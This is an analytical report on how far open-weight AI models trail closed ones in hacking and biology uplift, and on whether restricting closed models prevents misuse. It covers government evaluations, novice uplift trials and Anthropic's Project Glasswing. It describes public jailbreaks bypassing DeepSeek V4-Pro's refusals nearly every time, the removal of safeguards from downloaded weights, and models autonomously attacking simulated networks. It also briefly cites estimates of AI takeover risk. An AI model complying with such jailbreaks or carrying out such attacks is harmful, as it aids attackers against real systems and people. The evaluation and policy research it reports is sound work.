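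CAISI switched off the external filters on the closed models for these tests, so the scores reflect what someone with unrestricted access could do. An ordinary customer who runs into those filters might get more help with an attack from GLM-5.2, despite its lower scores.

GLM-5.2's refusals would do little to prevent misuse. It refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI considers these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals.

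### Hacking tests in Britain and the United States

The estimate of four to seven months that Hedlin cites comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

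AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own, using a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, although AISI's headline range covers both models.

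AISI considers the results from simulated networks weaker evidence than those from short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model gets stuck in a network, AISI also cannot tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up. But the closed models they had matched by July were all from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

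AISI's method probably understates the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because AISI did not tune its set-up for them. Scores also depend on the token limit. According to a summary of *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the security tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. Retrying its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens raised that figure to 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, so higher limits could raise the scores of both open and closed models and leave the gap unchanged. The same study put an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind.

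Comparisons at equal token limits also leave out price. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help with tasks V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with a step it never gets past.

### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. On Raschka's general measure, it was only 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out. The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking abilities, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much larger gap from the best closed models. The institutes did not name the closed American models, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives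 their average exploit score.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate achievements, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't have access to. Kimi K3 got a third of the available credit but never reached the most serious outcome, which is being able to run any code on the target. The news site The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 never reached it either, and suggests distillation as a possible reason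 for the gap.

K3's score was much closer to those of publicly available closed models. In CAISI's test earlier that month, Opus 4.8 had scored 38% and GPT-5.5 41%, both with their external filters off. The two tests are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. K3 seems to have trailed the strongest hacking models, such as Mythos Preview, by much more, and developers are most likely to restrict models of that kind.

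How far open-weight models trail closed ones on the simulated network, "The Last Ones", depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. K3 completed it in July, so by that standard open-weight models were about three months behind. But K3 succeeded in only one run out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. K3's success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try again without anyone noticing, but an attacker who gets only one chance would be far better off with a closed model.

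The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Real networks may be harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which has no defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose. The institutes also called their findings preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking level from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

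Three months later, the gap in hacking was still about half a year. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This gap is longer than AISI's four months on short tasks, but the two groups used different tests and rules for matching models, so the difference does not show that open-weight models had fallen further behind.

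Open-weight models had improved. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. These fixes gave the model a large hint about where to look, as ExploitBench does. Even so, GLM-5.3 produced finished attacks on a major browser, which neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 had managed in the institutes' Chrome tests.

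Closed models had improved as well. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder simulated network, which has stronger security controls and no planted route in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, with their safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI reported no open-weight results on this network and expects to test other developers' models later, so it is too early to say how far open-weight models trail on attacks of this kind.

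### The missing measurements in biology

No comparable set of public measurements exists for biological weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions could therefore look more dangerous on this test than one that could give correct instructions but refuses.

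GLM-5.2's good science scores are weak evidence too. GPQA Diamond includes biology, but its questions are multiple-choice, and FrontierScience's olympiad problems require short answers. Someone trying to make a pathogen would also need practical help, such as with working out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss comes closest to measuring the gap. The version trained for biology matched o3 on some tests and trailed it on others. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, but because of the tests where gpt-oss trailed, the overall gap was probably longer than that. The comparison also dates from August 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI could download the biology version. The hacking results can't be used to estimate this gap, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about any other ability.

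## What a restricted model would add for an attacker

A closed model can be months ahead on a benchmark and still help an attacker no more than an open-weight model does, if both are good enough for the attack or neither is. When success is possible but uncertain with either model, a small lead can matter a great deal. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice with an open-weight model has a 60% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a closed model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to about 17%, more than double. But if the novice can't complete one of the steps with either model, the project fails even if the closed model helps more with the other four.

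Researchers measure this kind of help in uplift trials, in which some people get AI models and others have to manage without them.

### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest of its kind.

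Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials to request. Half could search the internet but not use AI tools. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial comes close to measuring how much unrestricted closed models helped novices at the time.

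The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered a novice's chances at such a task by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

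The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The forecasts were 12% and 27%. At completion rates as low as the actual ones, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

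One possible explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. Another possible explanation is bad advice from the models, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found often when they reviewed the chat transcripts and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%).

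Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had led all of them to choose correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they expect newer models to help novices more.

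### Novices at a desk

Trials without laboratory work have given very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

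In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited scientific training each planned an attack based on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some used an unreleased model, some used ordinary web search, and some used web search on one day and revised their plan with the model on another. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which plans people had used the model for.

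Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, but they did find it for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model before releasing it more widely. Their standard for material uplift was demanding, since the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scoring range, and each improvement had to be statistically significant. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades reflect the experts' opinions of what would have worked.

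The studies are easier to reconcile if knowledge and execution are separate obstacles. AI greatly helps novices answer difficult questions, but correct answers are only part of a workable plan, which is itself only part of making a weapon. People with more training may be better placed to use the answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, 33 biologists with PhDs attempted harder planning tasks. Those with access to Anthropic's models earned 64% of the points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, although even the best plans from the group with model access had flaws.

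None of these trials compared open-weight models with closed ones, so they do not show how much harm withholding a closed model would prevent. If 5% of novices finished with an open-weight model and 10% with a closed one, a trial comparing the two would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group.

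### What open-weight models already know about biology

Without such a trial, the best evidence is the models' test scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on four tests that Zhang and colleagues also used, though some are newer versions.

| Test | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
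| Molecular biology | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research questions | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models, including OpenAI's older gpt-oss, beat the expert score on the human pathogen test. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices had roughly quadrupled their scores on that test with AI's help. An open-weight model could probably provide most of that gain now, so withholding a closed model would do little to prevent it. The experts' scores are a rough guide, because on most of these tests each expert answered only questions matched to their field. Reflection AI also warns that high scores do not show that a model can improve anyone's laboratory work.

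Closed models still lead on longer pieces of work. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the published results of biomedical studies, using 25 tasks drawn from studies published after the models' training. When given data and tools, the closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average and the open-weight models 70%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81%, while the three best closed models passed 93% to 95%. The tasks involve data analysis unrelated to weapons, but they require a model to get a series of decisions right, as Active Site's DNA task did. If a closed model is also more reliable at planning experiments, it could give a novice a real advantage even where both models know the same facts.

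The biological case for restricting closed models therefore depends more on how reliably they can help an attacker than on whether they provide secret knowledge. The case is strongest if the best closed models can now guide a novice through a whole project and open-weight models cannot yet. It is unclear from the published trials whether this is true.

### Hacking

A model can carry out much of a hacking attack itself, so a hacking test comes closer to measuring the real outcome than a biology quiz does. In the joint British and American tests, leading closed models could turn many of the Chrome flaws into complete attacks, while Kimi K3 could not turn any. A model that stops just short of a working exploit is of little use to someone who cannot write one, but an experienced hacker might be able to complete it. Withholding a closed model that can produce complete attacks therefore hinders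 novices more than experts.

A restricted model's advantage disappears on easier targets. Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it access, so an attacker with such a target has little reason to want a better model. The advantage also disappears as open-weight models improve. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits in October suggest that these models are becoming capable of some attacks on browsers, at least when a published fix shows where to look. A restricted model still helps most against well-defended targets and with previously unknown flaws.

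### How well open-weight safeguards hold

An open-weight model is an alternative for attackers only if it will help them, and its safeguards do little to prevent that. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but attacks that needed little skill got around its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every category. One attack that was already public had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model and worked on this one unchanged.

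The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when its safeguards failed, so attackers would not have to settle for a much weaker model. However, the bypass rate measures how often the model complied, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability as:

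effective capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related test questions

A model's effective capability is its accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers, and the safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose two models answer 10% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 90% without them. If one is 70% accurate, its effective capability rises from 7% to 63%. If the other is 35% accurate, its effective capability rises from 3.5% to 31.5%. Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that removing safeguards raised effective capability more in larger models. The accuracy figures come from harmless multiple-choice questions, so they measure background knowledge rather than the ability to guide an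 attack.

Removing a weaker model's safeguards may make little difference to an attacker. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of a medium-sized open-weight model without its refusals. The model produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none was complete enough to follow at home or went beyond what is on the web. The tests left out biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment.

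The safeguards of closed models have also been weak. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models they used, despite the safeguards. If a closed model's protections are that weak, an attacker doesn't need to switch to an open-weight one, and the closed model's restrictions prevent very little. Developers have since added stronger filters, but Amazon still found ways past Fable's filter.

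### Could developers make open-weight safeguards last?

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive when users modify a model. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one case, it took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to withstand modification better than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just changing its behaviour.

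If this works, it also makes restricting closed models more useful, because attackers would have a weaker model to fall back on. It doesn't have to stop every attacker. A novice who lacks the skill to choose a DNA fragment probably also lacks the skill to collect specialist data and retrain a large model.

There are serious doubts about these safeguards, though. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make undoing it burdensome. OpenAI's data filtering did not work well on gpt-oss. Filters can also discard many harmless documents, and it may be impossible to separate dangerous hacking knowledge from what defenders need. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods promoted as tamper-resistant failed after small changes to the attack.

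The same problem affects models trained on biological sequences. Evo 2's developers, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such filtering slows attackers down without stopping them, and that language models can help people undo it. A closed coding model could therefore help an attacker modify an open-weight biology model, even if the coding model refuses to discuss biology.

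### Who would switch?

An attacker who has to use an open-weight model instead of a closed one faces some combination of extra cost, extra work and worse results. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it needs about 250 gigabytes of memory, roughly eight times what a top gaming graphics card has. Qwen3.8 27B would fit on one card, but it passed only 56% of the *BioStudyBench* tasks with data, compared with 81% for GLM-5.3. Renting access to a large open-weight model avoids the hardware cost. Struppek and colleagues, for example, ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service. But renting loses the privacy of a downloaded model, because the company providing access may be able to see the attacker's requests.

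These difficulties matter much more to some attackers than to others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still held back by limited expertise and resources. Organised groups can combine what they learn with skilled people and equipment. Insiders at a laboratory can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could do more damage than a big improvement to a plot with little chance of success. Withholding a closed model is likely to make the most difference to lone actors and small groups, who are the least able to prepare and run a good substitute.

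Known cases suggest that offenders often use whichever model works best or is most convenient. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already on the internet, so this was a case of convenience rather than uplift. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Such a group could surely have run a Chinese open-weight model, so its choice of a closed American one is some evidence that closed models offered skilled attackers something extra at the time.

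Offenders turn to open-weight models when closed models will not do what they want and an open-weight model is good enough. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have trained versions of open-weight language models specifically for malicious tasks.

Neither kind of evidence shows the true proportions of misuse involving open and closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can look for misuse on their own services, but nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer, so developers' reports will always contain more cases involving closed models. An offender who succeeds with a downloaded model may never appear in any report.

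This difference in visibility is also an argument against restricting closed models. If restrictions drive offenders to models that nobody monitors, developers can no longer spot them, close their accounts and warn the police. In the earlier invented example, attackers succeed 1.0% of the time with the closed model and 0.4% with the open one. Letting attackers use the closed model under observation would be safer only if monitoring stopped more than 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

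That is a demanding standard for monitoring, but developers can both monitor users and refuse to help them. A developer that refuses a request has still seen it and can investigate the person who sent it. The argument is stronger against keeping a model off the market altogether or banning whole groups of customers, because would-be attackers then never reveal themselves to the developer.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll

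In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. In most years nobody would die. Nearly all the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which he puts at about 30 million deaths.

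Greenblatt thinks open-weight models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people want to commit bioterrorism. A first attack could also inspire imitators, as mass shootings have.

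The estimate is relative to a world in which nobody releases such a model with open weights and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse. The 100,000 deaths would therefore result from losing both protections at once. If closed models already readily help attackers, releasing an open-weight model adds fewer deaths. A single closed developer cannot claim to save 100,000 lives a year by withholding its model, because the result also depends on every other developer.

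Despite this toll, Greenblatt thinks that releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because he is much more worried about AI systems taking control from people. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people, through takeovers and in other ways. Open-weight releases would have to reduce those expected deaths by only about one part in 16,000 to offset a year of extra deaths from bioterrorism. He thinks they could do so by letting independent researchers study and modify capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

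He still would not campaign for such releases, because the deaths are more certain than the benefits. He would call a release a unilateral and aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate body had approved it. He also wants developers of open-weight models to filter virology out of the training data and push for better screening of DNA orders. He thinks open release would probably become harmful if models could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive on their own.

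One critic objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by releasing only small models, and attackers would wait longer for a dangerous one. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit would shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. His argument also depends heavily on his high estimate of the risk from AI takeover. Someone who thinks that risk is tiny, or that independent research will barely reduce it, would see little benefit to weigh against the 100,000 deaths.

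The laboratory evidence bears on the other side of Greenblatt's calculation. Shortly before he wrote, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave amateurs significant help with such weapons. Active Site's participants used Opus 4 and its rivals, and the small effect suggests that models of that generation had probably not crossed the threshold, at least for people with so little experience. Open-weight models have since overtaken that generation on general measures of ability. If the threshold lies among the models of 2026, closed developers may still be holding back the kind of help Greenblatt had in mind. If open-weight models have already crossed it, the world already faces the risk of those deaths, and restricting closed models can prevent only any further harm that the stronger models would add.

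## What defenders can do before open-weight models catch up

Restricting a closed model may be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers, depending on how much defenders get done in the meantime. The best-known attempt to use such a delay began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public.

### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which argues against proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. A government can track the few companies that train the most advanced models, because training them takes enormous computing power. Containing one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder because the computing power it requires keeps falling. Toner writes that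 a gaming computer can often do what required a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. A permanent ban would require watching more and more people and would become less effective over time.

Toner also disagrees with supporters of open models who end their argument there, because the danger remains. She wants society to prepare during the buffer and to make it longer. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, and testers can do so by forecasting the ability sooner. She is not confident that the buffer will always be long enough, because AI might improve too quickly or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

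Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such an interval exists. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power to train a model in year *t*, the model's performance is:

performance = *fₜ*(*i*)

The function *fₜ* depends on that year's hardware and training methods. As these improve, the same performance costs less, so more developers can reach any given level each year. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The biggest spenders also get better performance for their money, so they usually stay ahead and encounter new dangers first.

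Pilz and colleagues conclude that society's ability to protect itself depends on how long it takes a dangerous ability to spread from the leading developers who first encounter it to malicious or careless people. They want governments to require these developers to assess this risk thoroughly and share what they learn. Publishing a model's weights shortens the available time because others no longer have to pay for training.

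*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides preparations into avoidance, defence and remedy. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). In the marginal-risk formula, avoidance lowers the number of attempts, *N*. Defence lowers the attacker's chance of success with any model, so both *p* and *q* fall. Remedy lowers the harm, *H*.

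Unlike restrictions on closed models, these measures also work against attackers who use open-weight models. Bernardi and colleagues see them as a complement to restrictions rather than a replacement, but expect restrictions to become less feasible as the number of developers able to train dangerous models grows.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In the earlier invented example, attackers succeed ten times a year with the closed model and four times with the open-weight one, so a six-month lead prevents three successes in total. If defenders spend those six months fixing flaws and halve the attackers' chances, attackers will succeed five times a year instead of ten when they get the better model. The fixes therefore prevent five successes every year for as long as the defences hold.

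However, defenders might have done the same work if everyone had received the model at once. The table compares the possibilities, assuming preparations take six months and have no effect until complete.

| Scenario | Successes in first six months | Successes in second six months | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint, no preparation | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Restraint, no preparation | 2 | 5 | 47 |
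| No restraint, preparation | 5 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Restraint and preparation | 2 | 2.5 | 24.5 |

Over five years, preparation prevents 22.5 successful attacks and restraint prevents three, and neither number depends on whether the other measure is taken. Restraint should be credited with more than three only if it changes what defenders do. A company that withholds a model as too dangerous may alarm people who would otherwise ignore the problem. Defenders may also work better before the attacks start than during them.

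Testing is also useful as a warning. If a developer withheld the model without telling anyone what it could do, defenders would not start preparing until the open-weight model arrived, and attackers would succeed five times in the second six months instead of 2.5 times.

Restricting the model can also do more harm than good if it keeps the model from too many defenders. Suppose the restriction leaves defenders slightly less prepared, so that attackers later succeed six times a year instead of five. After three years, the extra successful attacks will have offset the three that the restriction prevented.

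### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In the weeks before it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, Anthropic used the model to search for unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three programs had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

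Anthropic was more worried about the model exploiting flaws than finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and link them into complete attacks, and that this was a primary reason for the restricted release. Outside testing supported this concern, with the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reporting a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

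Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in April, which gave anyone following the tests about three months' notice before the open-weight Kimi K3 did the same.

Anthropic named its restricted release Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

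Anthropic then loosened the restriction in stages. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with filters and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5. Three days later, it switched off both models because of the government order, so defenders lost Mythos 5 too. Anthropic later restored both models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access and $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the Glasswing partners are moving to one of those levels.

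People without permission also reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. A developer can cut off intruders who use a model through its service, but a leak of the weights ends defenders' lead time immediately. Bernardi and colleagues cite the leak of Meta's first Llama model, which appeared online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

### How many flaws defenders have fixed

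The first results from large companies were impressive. Anthropic reported in the May 22 update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress on open-source software was slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A fix took two weeks on average. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already overloaded with bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

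Six months later, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws and called the results "underwhelming". Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws, but VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866.

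However, the count of 217 is too low. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 fixes among the 5,087 flaws it had reported, because it included fixes that maintainers had released without replying to the report. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found that the 217 were a subset of the 629. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, so the ledger is limited evidence of how much Glasswing has done for commercial software. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and ends its review with an advertisement for its products.

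VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled depends on the same undercount. It found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in September. The fuller count therefore rose by 208 in about eight weeks.

Even at 26 fixes a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, while open-weight models are only about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and others describe flaws that maintainers have no reason to fix. But outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws, so there are probably many real ones that maintainers haven't heard about.

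Finding flaws has become easier much faster than checking and fixing them has. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough people to check its findings. Its new service scans a project's code for free at the maintainers' request but leaves them to sort through the results. When VulnCheck wrote, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They had rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had nine left to assess. The outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real, so a report that skips their check may waste much more of a maintainer's time.

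Reports can also exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, and the maintainers put 51.3%. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. It had reported 120 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. Fewer, better reports might help defenders make more use of a short lead time.

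It is unclear how many attacks the fixes have prevented. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity, who wrote the review, sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But exploitation would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

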